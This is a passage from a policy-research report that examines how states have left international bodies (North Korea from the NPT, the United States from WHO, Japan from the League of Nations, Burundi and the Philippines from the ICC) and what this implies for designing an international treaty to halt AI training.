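More than twenty years later, governments have not agreed on whether North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* describes its exit as a move that the other parties "do not recognize as legally valid", which slightly overstates the record. According to the IAEA's fact sheet, neither the parties, nor the three governments that keep the treaty's official copies, nor the Security Council ever issued an agreed statement on North Korea's status. The parties have collectively declined to recognise the withdrawal, but they have not rejected it.

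Resolution 1718 is ambiguous about whether North Korea had left the treaty. The Council demanded that North Korea return, which implies that it had left, but also that it retract its announcement of withdrawal, which implies that it had not actually left. The Council also ordered North Korea to meet the obligations of a party whether or not it was one, which made the question less important.

UN documents continued to list North Korea among the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a note that its status was uncertain. At the 2005 Review Conference, a meeting the parties hold about every five years, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate aside, neither displaying it nor officially removing it.

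The International Peace Institute gives three reasons for the reluctance to recognise North Korea's withdrawal. If North Korea came back, it would be convenient to have no official withdrawal as a precedent. Recognising the exit would also force the parties either to do nothing, which would make it look acceptable to build up a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave, or to punish a state for using a right that Article X affirms. Finally, recognition would create a new kind of country, one that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, left the treaty, and acquired them.

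These are good reasons, particularly the second. But the ambiguity also made returning to the NPT a concession that North Korea could trade. In 2005 it offered to return as part of a deal for aid and security assurances.

### Conditional permission or sovereign right

The argument about one day's notice is part of a larger disagreement over whether withdrawal under Article X is conditional on reasons that others may examine. Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the treaty, hold that the Security Council and the other parties may judge whether a state's reasons are adequate. Bunn and Rhinelander argue the same from the negotiating record. They cite Mohammed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations and thought that the Council might respond to a withdrawal with sanctions.

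In their view, the Council could have ordered North Korea to remain a party until the dispute was over, to restore the situation that existed before its breach, or to give up equipment. They also argue that the Council keeps these powers after the 90-day notice period ends, because a threat to peace does not end with it.

The other camp reads the clause as a right that nobody else may review. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (Joyner, 2012) describes it as giving any party the right to withdraw unilaterally. The wording supports this reading, since the clause says "if it decides" and requires a state to list only the events that "it regards" as the cause. Even people who wanted withdrawal to have consequences have accepted the point. In 2005 an American delegate, Ms Horn, called withdrawal "a sovereign right" and then set out how other states could respond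 (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Nielsen and Simpson, who traced the drafting, found that the negotiators had put both positions into the text. The clause was apparently a compromise between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments also had to consider states such as Italy and West Germany, which worried that NATO might dissolve and leave them without protection. Those states would have found it hard to accept an exit that required approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The exit clause was one of the concessions needed to get such countries to join.

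The two camps differ less in practice than in principle, because the Security Council has the same powers under the Charter, and its permanent members the same veto, on either view. The conditional reading would matter more if the treaty's parties had their own body that could rule on a withdrawal notice by majority vote. An AI treaty could create such a body.

### Proposals to make leaving costly

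Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, writes that the failure to deter withdrawal "has certainly not been due to a lack of ideas". Most of these ideas date from just after North Korea's exit, and few of them try to forbid leaving. Germany's 2004 proposal was the boldest, since an accusation alone would have barred a state from leaving. Other proposals were that a departing state should first prove its full compliance through inspections, or that parties could voluntarily give up the right to leave until the next review conference.

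Continuing liability attracted more support. Germany's paper also said that a state would remain responsible after leaving for breaches it had committed as a party. American diplomats took the same position. Scoop's *NPT Article X*, the text of a 2005 statement, says that a state that withdraws before remedying its violations "remains accountable" for them.

In September 2009 the Security Council adopted part of this programme in Resolution 1887. It committed to addressing any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, including the reasons given, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. Bunn and Rhinelander had made a similar proposal four years earlier, suggesting that the Council announce in advance that it would assess any withdrawal. The Council also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand that a state return nuclear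 material and equipment if it left, and urged them to insist that safeguards on those supplies continue.

In the resolution, the Council promised to consider any withdrawal but did not commit to any particular response. The permanent members kept their vetoes, and the passages on exports are only recommendations. The promise is untested, because no state has given notice of withdrawal since.

#### Return of supplied material

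The argument for making a withdrawing state return what it received is that other countries supplied the goods on condition that it was a party under inspection, so it should lose them when it stops being one. Horn argued that this was not new, because the IAEA's statute already provides for taking back materials and equipment from a state that breaks its safeguards agreement and does not correct the breach within a reasonable time.

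North Korea's case gives little support to a clause requiring a withdrawing state to return nuclear materials and equipment supplied from abroad. Bunn and Rhinelander write that North Korea would have to use materials or equipment acquired as a party in order to build weapons. The International Peace Institute's history suggests otherwise. North Korea designed its 5-megawatt reactor itself, began building it in 1979, six years before it joined the treaty, and fuelled it with uranium from its own mines. A return clause might have recovered the small Soviet research reactor and not much more. Such a clause works only against a state that depended on foreign supply and still does. For AI the equivalent would be advanced chips, and a demand for their return would hurt a country that imports them far more than one that designs its own or has them made at home.

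#### Safeguards that survive exit

A state's inspection agreement under the NPT ends when the state leaves the treaty, but the IAEA also has an older kind of agreement that covers particular facilities and does not depend on NPT membership. North Korea signed one in 1977 for its research reactor and a related installation, eight years before it joined the NPT. One fix is to put more facilities under such agreements, so that a state that leaves the treaty must still accept inspectors there.

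This closes the legal gap, and a new treaty should probably copy it. It wouldn't have kept the inspectors in North Korea, which expelled them all in December 2002 while it was still obliged to admit them. But after an exit, other governments could point to a plain breach instead of arguing about whether the state had merely used a right.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, revisited the subject in 2020. According to Ford, he thought it "impossible" to deny parties the right to withdraw, since the treaty grants it, and looked instead for measures that could be put in place beforehand to dissuade them. The parties have not been able to agree on any such measures. Amending the treaty would open its other provisions to amendment too, and the International Peace Institute reports that most observers expected that to end in disarray or worse.

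### The 2026 Review Conference

Withdrawal was on the list of subjects for the Review Conference that met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. A United Nations notice named "measures to address withdrawal from the Treaty" among the issues that the parties would probably consider. Two years earlier eleven states had submitted a paper, the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), which covered ways of discouraging withdrawal. (The group has eleven members, in spite of its name.)

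The 2026 NPT Review Conference adopted nothing on the subject because it failed, for the third time in a row, to adopt an outcome document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the main dispute was over a sentence about Iran, which Iran would not accept and the United States would not drop. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. The United States tried to have seven paragraphs on improving the review process adopted as a separate decision, but this failed after Russia and China objected.

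An agreed text would probably not have done much about withdrawal either. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the themes of the last draft as disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review process, and withdrawal is not among them. The first draft repeated the parties' concern about North Korean weapons. The second dropped that sentence over the protests of several delegations, and the last did not mention North Korea at all, apparently because Russia objected. South Korea's delegate regretted that the document could not carry "even a simple message" on the matter.

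The next Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference is due in 2031, twenty-eight years after North Korea's withdrawal. The parties decide by consensus, so any state that wants to keep withdrawal easy, or any ally of a state that has already left, can block new exit rules. A treaty that needs strict exit terms therefore has to include them from the start.

### What one exit shows about an AI halt

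North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and kept them. As of the 2026 review conference, no other party had left. This could reassure someone designing a halt to AI training, since the treaty survived its worst defection, but it also supports the opposite conclusion, that a determined state can simply leave. Both conclusions need some qualification.

Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) helped North Korea less than it appears. Before it withdrew, it had already hidden waste, spoiled the evidence in its reactor core and expelled the inspectors. It could have run the same reactor unmonitored while remaining a party in name. Leaving removed a legal duty that it was already ignoring, and gave other governments an excuse to treat its weapons programme as a legal question about Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause. For a body overseeing an AI halt,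 the event to worry about would be losing access to data centres, which could happen weeks before any notice of withdrawal or without one.

A state that breaks the NPT can gain by staying in it, for instance by keeping a vote at conferences that decide by consensus. This affects how much we can conclude from the fact that no other state has left. Iran has had repeated disputes with the IAEA without leaving the treaty, although Evans's *Assessing Iran's Possible Grounds for Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* notes that its officials have alluded to the possibility.

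South Korea and Japan stayed in the treaty even though they had the most to fear from North Korea's weapons and had the industry to build their own. They most likely stayed because they had American protection and a strong interest in keeping everyone else bound by the treaty. Most other parties did not want nuclear weapons in the first place, and North Korea's bomb did not change that.

North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed little for the roughly 190 remaining parties. Few members of an AI halt would be so little affected by a departure. If the United States or China left, the other would have an immediate reason to resume training.

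The Security Council imposed sanctions 45 months after North Korea's exit, more than six times the lead of about seven months that Finke gives the United States over China in AI. It acted then because North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, which is hard to miss or explain away. A finished training run has no obvious equivalent. If a halt body waited for proof that a departed member had trained a forbidden model, it would probably get that proof only when the model was released or did harm. Its members would have to agree beforehand that expelling inspectors, or just giving notice of withdrawal, triggers the response.

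## The two United States withdrawals from the World Health Organization

The United States has twice given notice of withdrawal from WHO, in July 2020 and January 2025. It retracted the first notice, and its government considers the second withdrawal complete. The main American complaint was about how WHO had treated China, where the first known cases of COVID-19 appeared. Much of the argument concerns an emergency declaration that contained no accusation.

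### The 2020 notice

In mid-April 2020 President Trump froze American funding for WHO. On 18 May he wrote to Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, and threatened to make the freeze permanent and reconsider American membership if the organisation did not commit to major improvements within thirty days. He did not wait for the deadline. Eleven days later he announced that the United States was ending its relationship with WHO, and on 6 July his government gave formal notice of withdrawal.

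The freeze is reflected in American voluntary contributions to WHO, which fell to $105 million in the 2020 fiscal year, the lowest in a decade, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), a reference page by an American health-policy research group. The United States went from WHO's largest contributor to its third largest.

It is unclear whether the threat achieved anything. On 19 May, the day after Trump's letter, the World Health Assembly asked Tedros to arrange an independent review of the pandemic response. But the European Union had drafted that resolution, and Australia had been calling for an inquiry for weeks, so the review would probably have happened without the letter.

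The notice needed a year to take effect, and the presidential election fell within that year. Joe Biden retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, the day he took office. If WHO's notice period had been three months, like that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States would have been out by early October 2020 and Biden would have had to apply to rejoin. An advantage of a long notice period is that a new government may take office in time to retract the notice.

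### The 2025 notice

Trump gave his second notice at the start of a four-year term, so the one-year notice period would end while he was still in office, unlike that of his 2020 notice. The executive order he signed on 20 January 2025 revoked Biden's retraction of the 2020 notice (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization*, 2025). The government could have argued that this revived the old notice, whose one-year period had long since ended, much as North Korea claimed in 2003 that only one day of its earlier notice period remained. Instead, it gave new notice on 22 January and waited a full year.

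The United States stopped acting as a member before its withdrawal took effect. The withdrawal order told officials to stop payments and recall American staff "with all practicable speed", and to leave the negotiations on a new pandemic treaty. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Fact Sheet*, the United States suspended or ended "hundreds" of joint activities with WHO and left all its committees and working groups. On 22 January 2026 the department announced that the withdrawal was complete.

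Trump attached no demand to the second notice, so WHO had nothing to accept or refuse. Tedros asked Washington to reconsider and said he would welcome its suggestions for reform, VOV World reported from the Executive Board's meeting in early 2025.

### The American case

In the order, Trump justified leaving by saying that WHO had mishandled COVID-19 and other health crises, had failed to adopt "urgently needed reforms", and could not show that it was independent of "the inappropriate political influence of WHO member states". He also complained that WHO demanded "unfairly onerous payments".

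The most detailed version of the first charge is in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement by CDC, the American public-health agency. It accuses WHO of losing "critical weeks" by delaying its declarations of a global emergency and then a pandemic. It says WHO's leaders praised China's response despite evidence that China was under-reporting cases and suppressing information. It also faults WHO for playing down transmission by people without symptoms and for being slow to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Finally, it criticizes a WHO report for rejecting the possibility that scientists had created the virus, even though China had withheld genetic sequences from early cases and information about the Wuhan laboratories.

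In *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health and*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accused WHO of pursuing an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests" and of obstructing information that could have saved American lives. They said they were acting for small businesses devastated by "WHO-driven restrictions" and for Americans harmed by WHO's "inactivity", thus blaming WHO for doing both too much and too little. *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) reports that officials also complained that none of WHO's nine chief executives has been an American.

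The complaint about money is weaker than it looks. In the order, Trump complained about compulsory dues and said that China contributes "nearly 90 percent less" than the United States, but that gap must come mostly from voluntary contributions. The American share of dues was 22 percent, so a share 90 percent smaller would be about 2 percent, yet China became the largest payer of dues once the United States stopped paying. By the health department's figures, the United States paid on average $111 million a year in dues and gave roughly $570 million more voluntarily.

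### Eight days in January 2020

WHO answered on 24 January 2026, and *US withdrawal from WHO ‘risks global safety’, agency says in detailed rebuttal* (UN News, 2026) summarises the reply. WHO said that it had asked China for more information as soon as it heard of the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019, and had alerted the world before China reported a first death on 11 January. When Tedros declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January, there were fewer than 100 known cases and no deaths outside China. WHO also said it had never recommended lockdowns, mask mandates or vaccine mandates, which answers most of the complaint about "WHO-driven restrictions". It conceded that "no organization or government got everything right" but stood by its response (text reproduced in Nation Dates NZ, 2026).

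The best outside judgement on the timing comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, the review that the Assembly had requested in May 2020. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel, which reported in May 2021. The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, when Tedros's committee of outside experts first met. The experts were divided, and Tedros declared the emergency only after they met again on 30 January.

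WHO was late, as Washington says, but by about eight days, not weeks. The American count of weeks must also include the time until 11 March, when Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal effect under the rules of the time, since the January declaration was already the highest alarm WHO could raise. The panel was harsher about what governments did next. Most waited to see how bad the outbreak would get, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. It also blamed the rules, under which WHO needed a government's cooperation to confirm and publish news of an outbreak.

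Some of the other American charges have substance too. Stobbe and Shastri report for the Associated Press that WHO once advised people against wearing masks, and took until 2024 to officially reverse its claim that the virus was not airborne. WHO now says that all hypotheses about the virus's origins remain open, and Tedros has pressed China for the early viral sequences. WHO's assurance that it acts "without fear or favour" doesn't really answer the complaint that its leaders praised China in public while China was holding back information.

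WHO may have had a reason to avoid criticizing China publicly in January 2020. It had no inspectors with a right to enter Wuhan, so it relied largely on what China chose to tell it, and a public accusation could have led China to stop sharing information. A body in this position can look captured if it stays polite to protect its access to information, but it will learn less if it speaks bluntly.

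### Leaving a body that is too mild

North Korea gave notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty when inspectors demanded access to its sites. WHO had made no finding against the United States, which said it was leaving because WHO had been too soft on another state. So a body that goes easy on an accused state to keep it as a member may lose that state's rival.

This would be awkward for a body overseeing an AI halt, because the United States and China would each want it to be strict with the other. Suppose the body received weak evidence of a secret training run in one of them. If it raised the alarm, the accused country might withdraw, and if it spent a month checking first, the other government could say that the delay had wasted critical weeks.

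The Trump administration's general dislike of international organisations may explain the American exit better than WHO's conduct does. Biden's government had the same record of that conduct to judge by, and chose to stay. Bosi, writing for Völkerrechtsblog, places the second withdrawal within a broader American retreat from international organisations, and quotes a national security strategy that objects to "sovereignty-sapping incursions" by such bodies. On this reading, the United States would have left even a stricter WHO.

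The United States would probably have left WHO in 2025 whatever the organization did, since Trump signed the order within hours of taking office and asked for nothing. This is less clear for 2020, when he had been president for more than three years without leaving, and the pandemic changed his mind. A government already inclined to leave seems to have used WHO's mildness as its occasion to do so.

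### A right to leave, with a bill attached

WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but the United States has a special right to leave because Congress insisted on one before approving membership. Congress's joint resolution reserved a right to withdraw "on a one-year notice", provided that the United States met its financial obligations "in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". President Truman accepted the constitution on those terms in 1948, and the first World Health Assembly unanimously approved the acceptance.

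In his January 2026 report to the Executive Board, Tedros left two questions about this wording to WHO's members. The first is whether the "current" year is the year of the notice or the year the withdrawal takes effect, which matters little for now because the United States has paid its dues for neither. The second is whether payment is a condition of leaving or a separate promise.

Lawyers writing for Just Security argue that payment is a condition of withdrawal. They rely on the provision's plain words and its purpose. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained at a hearing in July 1947 that the United States should pay for the year in which it leaves so that "we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements". If the lawyers are right, the United States is still a member.

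The American government rejects this, and an official told the Associated Press that the United States had no obligation to pay before withdrawing. *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes the State Department as saying that the cost to American taxpayers "has been too high as it is". That explains why the government doesn't want to pay, but it doesn't address what the resolution means. A better argument is that the proviso is a promise to pay, in which case the United States has left but still owes the money, as a former tenant can owe rent. Israel took roughly this view at the Executive Board, saying that other disputes between a state and WHO do not affect the right to withdraw.

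The 1947 hearing is evidence against that reading, and so is the form of the resolution, which attaches the payment directly to the right to withdraw. The choice of reading makes little practical difference, because WHO cannot collect the money either way. Lawrence Gostin, a health-law scholar at Georgetown University, argues that under American law the country needs an act of Congress to leave, because it joined through one.

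### How much the United States owes

News reports at the time of the exit gave different totals for the United States' debt to the WHO. The Associated Press reported more than $133 million, Bloomberg Government about $260 million (*US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million*, 2026), and CIDRAP $278 million.

All three figures probably describe the same debt. Just Security breaks down the smallest, $133 million, into about $3 million left over from 2023 and $65 million for each of 2024 and 2025. But Fletcher (2026), in *Argentina*, puts the dues for those two years at $260.6 million, so $65 million is only about half of a year's bill. WHO bills its larger contributors half in US dollars and half in Swiss francs, and the $133 million is very likely the dollar half alone. The dollar fell against the franc in 2025, so the franc half now costs more dollars than when WHO set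 the dues, which would explain how $260 million became $278 million.

If this is correct, Just Security's figure of over $77 million for the 2026 dues is also only half of that year's total, which would be about $155 million. That total is consistent with WHO's 20 percent increase in dues for 2026 and 2027.

### What WHO's members decided

The Executive Board met in the first week of February 2026 but did not advise the Assembly on the American withdrawal, as it was supposed to. Only Israel, of the board's 34 members, spoke about the matter, according to the AFP report *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026), published by Ahram Online. China, which was not on the board, expressed astonishment that so many members "remain silent". It said that major countries should not use WHO when it suited them and abandon it when it did not.

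In May a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed, by consensus and without debate, to suspend the United States' voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues remained unpaid. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reports that the same resolution covered nine developing countries, including Nigeria, Panama and Burundi. Iran stayed off the list by paying enough of its arrears.

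Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former legal counsel, called this technical decision "consequential", because an organisation can suspend the vote only of a state that it still regards as a member. The members kept their legal position without having to state it at the Assembly, and so avoided a confrontation with Washington. They did much the same with Argentina that week. WHO adds a note to its references to the United States that the notice of withdrawal is "pending consideration". KFF, however, already counts 193 members, excluding the United States.

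Rubio and Kennedy complained in January that WHO would not hand over the American flag from outside its headquarters, on the grounds that WHO had not approved the withdrawal. Staff had taken the flag down by early February.

The suspension has little effect on the United States, since it does not attend. In May 2026 it missed the World Health Assembly for the first time, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. But the timing is bad for Washington, because the Assembly of May 2027 will choose Tedros's successor, and China has nominated a candidate, Song Li, as NDTV's *China Announces Candidate For WHO Chief* reports. The United States left because of Chinese influence, and it will have no vote on whether a Chinese official leads the organisation unless it first pays the debt that it denies having to pay.

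### Money and staff

The United States supplied 15.6 percent of WHO's revenue in 2022 and 2023. When it gave notice, WHO was planning a base budget, which excludes emergency operations and polio, of $5.3 billion for 2026 and 2027. The board first proposed cutting this to $4.9 billion. The final budget was $4.2 billion, 21 percent less than originally planned.

That percentage compares the budget with a plan. The fall from the previous two years' budget is smaller. KFF puts it at 9 percent, with a whole programme budget of $6.2 billion.

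*美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) cites an internal document, obtained by Reuters, showing that WHO had 9,401 employees at the start of 2025 and lost 2,371 of them, about a quarter, within six months through layoffs and voluntary departures. KFF counts almost 3,000 lost posts, or 22 percent, which implies a larger starting total. WHO also merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. Tedros told staff that 2025 had been the hardest year in WHO's history, but by October 2026 he was saying that the organisation had reached a stable footing.

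The loss of American money was large enough to account for most of the $1.1 billion cut in the WHO's base budget, though other governments' cuts to foreign aid also contributed. The health department's averages imply that the United States had been giving about $1.4 billion over two years. Some of that went to polio and emergencies, which the base budget leaves out.

WHO has tried to depend less on voluntary contributions, which made up 83 percent of its revenue in 2024 and 2025. Its members have raised their dues by 20 percent twice and intend dues to cover half of the budget by 2030. In May 2026 Tedros was still asking them to approve the three remaining increases, according to WHO (2026).

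China has filled little of the gap so far. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China now pays the largest dues but gave little in voluntary contributions in 2025. In May 2025 a Chinese vice-premier promised $500 million over five years, but 林 writes that seventeen months later nobody could trace a payment. The withdrawal therefore raised China's standing in WHO at almost no cost to China, roughly the opposite of what Washington said it wanted.

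### Lost information

Losing information could harm a body that polices a danger more than losing money. American scientists had worked in WHO's headquarters and regional offices, and some were on the team that WHO sent to China in February 2020. The US government recalled its staff in 2025. Iraola Iribarren's *The United States has officially left WHO, ending a year of controversial* reports that US health agencies also stopped most outside communication for several weeks that January. The agencies afterwards dealt with their European and African counterparts one by one.

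Both the WHO and the United States lose from the withdrawal. The Infectious Diseases Society of America warned that the United States would drop out of the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, through which laboratories share the virus samples used to decide what goes into each year's flu vaccine. American officials admitted in January 2026 that they had not resolved the loss of other countries' outbreak data. They planned to replace it through direct agreements but would not say how many they had. Gostin doubted that they would get more than a couple of dozen, and asked whether China, where many new viruses first appear, would sign one.

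A state that left an AI halt would similarly lose the inspectors' reports on its rivals. This is one of the few penalties for leaving that require no action by the international body. It would deter only a government that trusted the reports, however, and the United States complained that WHO's information about China could not be trusted.

### Who followed

Only Argentina has followed the United States in giving notice, and its dues for 2024 and 2025 totaled just $8 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Withdraws from WHO, Executive Board Pauses Approval of New Resolutions*. Its ambassador told WHO's board that Argentina would still respect the International Health Regulations, the treaty that obliges governments to report dangerous outbreaks, and would stay in the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's semi-independent arm in the Americas. The United States has so far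 stayed in that organization too, despite owing it $136.5 million.

Partial membership can leave a country's obligations uncertain. Think Global Health describes a cluster of hantavirus cases in early 2026 on a cruise ship that had left an Argentine port. It was unclear whether Argentina had to report the cases to WHO or to the regional body, and whether WHO's emergency procedures applied to Argentina at all.

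Israel is the country most likely to leave next. Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw* quotes Israel's representative, who said in February 2026 that there were strong public calls at home to leave. The representative also said that other nations might follow "even without formal departure", by losing interest, paying less and cooperating elsewhere. Cuts in other countries' contributions suggest that this has partly happened already, and a count of formal withdrawals would not show it.

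Most governments have instead backed international cooperation on pandemics. In May 2025, four months after Trump's order, 124 WHO members voted to adopt the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for pandemics. Eleven abstained, and the United States did not take part. *Just 3 Nations Reject UN Pandemic Declaration*, in the newsletter The Gold Report, reports that the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on pandemics in October 2026 by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against.

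### Later emergencies and the new regulations

If the American threat made WHO more cautious or more eager to declare emergencies, its later declarations should show the effect. One declaration suggests eagerness. In July 2022 Tedros declared an outbreak of mpox an emergency without his expert committee's agreement, which no Director-General had done before. In January 2020 he had waited for a divided committee to agree. But the independent panel had also said that WHO was too slow, and by 2022 the United States was back as a member, with voluntary contributions of $694 million that fiscal year. Learning from criticism explains the change at least as well as fear of another exit does.

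WHO's members also amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. Among other changes, they created a "pandemic emergency" category above the existing "public health emergency of international concern". The United States took an active part in the negotiations under Biden. The 2025 notice came too late to affect the text, so any influence withdrawal had on it must have come from the 2020 threat or from the possibility that Trump would return.

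In January 2025 Trump declared that the amendments would not bind the United States, and in July Rubio and Kennedy formally rejected them. They said the changes gave WHO too much power over national responses and could lead to lockdowns or travel limits over merely "potential" risks. The other members went ahead, and the amendments came into force in September 2025.

The United States left WHO because WHO had been slow to raise the alarm, then rejected rules on raising it because they might let WHO act too soon. These positions can be reconciled if the government wanted a faster, more independent adviser with no authority over anyone. That would be reasonable to want from a health agency, but a body responsible for an AI halt could not work that way, because its purpose is to tell governments to stop.

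This kind of objection had some effect on the Pandemic Agreement, which says that nothing in it lets WHO order a country to impose lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. WHO already lacked that power, so the clause took nothing away, and many governments besides the American one faced voters who feared such orders. Still, the negotiators wrote the clause to reassure states that might otherwise stay out. An AI treaty would face the same pressure, and an equivalent clause would remove the power it most needs, which is to order a halt.

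### Who pays the inspectors

A state can withhold money from an international body without leaving it. The United States is still a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects stockpiles and oversees their destruction. In November 2026 the organisation's Director-General said that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes this largely to the United States, which had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million dues by October. The organisation planned to halt operations in December, and its work on newly discovered chemical weapons in Syria was at risk.

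A halt body would probably depend in the same way on the states it most needed to inspect. A rule requiring them to pay before leaving would not help much, since the United States wrote such a rule for itself in 1948 and then declined to follow it. Money that members pay in before the halt begins would be safer, because a government that leaves cannot withhold what it has already paid. The fund would have to be large. The chemical weapons organisation had a reserve of €8 million, less than half of one year's American dues, and has spent it all.

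## Other governments that faced adverse findings: Japan, Burundi, the Philippines and Iran

Japan lost a League of Nations vote on its own conduct and gave notice of withdrawal a month later, so its exit followed an adverse finding more directly than North Korea's exit from the NPT did. Burundi and the Philippines left the International Criminal Court while the court's prosecutor was looking into killings in those countries. Iran has been in formal breach of its inspection agreement since June 2025, and members of its parliament want to leave the NPT, but Iran is still a party.

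### Japan and the League of Nations

In September 1931 Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China, where Japan set up a puppet state called Manchukuo. China appealed to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The League sent a commission of inquiry led by a British peer, Lord Lytton. On 24 February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report that rejected Japan's claim of self-defence, refused to recognise Manchukuo and recommended that Japan pull its troops back. Forty-two members voted in favour, Japan voted against and Siam abstained. The president declared the vote unanimous because the votes of parties to a dispute did not count, and the Japanese delegation walked out.

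Japan's cabinet had decided a few days earlier to leave if the Assembly adopted the report, and the other members voted for it anyway. The prospect of losing Japan may have affected the report's contents more than the vote. Under Article 16 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, members had to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. The Assembly did not find that Japan had done so, so no member had to impose sanctions. Fear of a Japanese exit is only one possible reason. Britain had trade and colonies to protect in Asia and did not want to act without the United States, which had never joined the League. Britain did stop arms exports, but to China as well as Japan, and only for about two weeks.

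Japan gave formal notice of its withdrawal from the League of Nations on 27 March 1933. Its foreign minister, Count Uchida, complained that most of the League cared more about "inapplicable formulae" than about assuring peace, according to *JAPAN'S WITHDRAWAL*, a contemporary newspaper report on Papers Past. The Spectator's *Japan and the League* (1933) sharply criticised this and accused Japan of claiming to be "judge in her own cause". In its view, the notice was aimed more at the Japanese public than at other governments.

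The Covenant required two years' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, but the other members did nothing with the time. Japanese troops overran another Chinese province, Jehol, around the time of the vote. In December 1934, three months before its withdrawal from the League took effect, Japan also gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of its fleet.

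The Covenant also allowed a member to withdraw only if it had fulfilled all its international obligations by the time it left. On a strict reading, Japan could not leave while its troops were in Manchuria. The League did not insist on this. When Japan's notice period ended in March 1935, Secretary-General Joseph Avenol announced that Japan no longer had "any rights or obligations" towards the League. According to Time's *THE LEAGUE*, the Chinese delegate, Victor Hoo, objected at once that it was not for Avenol to interpret the Covenant, and that he had contradicted its clause on withdrawal.

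Hoo had the better legal argument, but it is hard to see what he could have gained by winning. Members that had not imposed sanctions on Japan in 1933 were not going to do so in 1935 because of a dispute over Japan's membership. Still, Avenol gave up a claim when he had nothing to lose by keeping it. WHO has been more careful with Argentina and the United States, and has not formally accepted the withdrawal of either.

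Japan lost its permanent seat on the League's Council and its vote. It kept Manchuria until 1945, and it also kept a group of formerly German Pacific islands that it governed under a League mandate. The Auckland Star (1933) argued that this would amount to annexation, since the League would lose any control over the islands, and predicted that Germany and perhaps Italy would make claims of their own. Japan voluntarily kept sending the League annual reports on the islands for some years. The Covenant had no rule about what happened to a mandate when its holder left the League. An AI treaty that gave members something valuable, such as a share in a joint research programme, would need a rule about what happens to that benefit when a member leaves.

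### Burundi, the Philippines and Article 127

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity, so it does not make adverse findings against governments as the IAEA's board does. But its prosecutor can open a *preliminary examination* to assess whether the court should investigate, and a president who may have ordered killings has good reason to fear one.

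Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice, unless the state names a later date. The state must still meet the obligations it incurred as a member, including financial ones. It must keep cooperating with investigations that began before the withdrawal took effect, and the court can continue with any matter that was "already under consideration" by then. Article 127 is more specific than Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, which preserves existing obligations in general but does not mention unfinished investigations.

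Burundi was the first state to withdraw under the article. In April 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza announced that he would seek a third term, and his security forces violently suppressed the protests that followed. The court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, opened a preliminary examination in April 2016. Burundi gave notice on 27 October 2016, and its withdrawal was due to take effect one year later. On 25 October 2017, two days before that date, the court's judges authorised a full investigation and kept the decision secret until November.

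The notice seems to have hurried the court. The judges decided before the date after which Burundi could argue that it no longer had to cooperate. But Burundi refused to cooperate, and the investigation has yet to produce a trial. The court had not publicly charged Nkurunziza when he died in 2020.

The Philippines left the court in a similar way. Rodrigo Duterte became president in 2016 after promising a violent crackdown on drugs, and began talking of leaving the court that November. Bensouda still opened a preliminary examination in February 2018. Five weeks later, Duterte declared that the Philippines was withdrawing "effective immediately". He could not shorten the notice period, and the exit took effect in March 2019.

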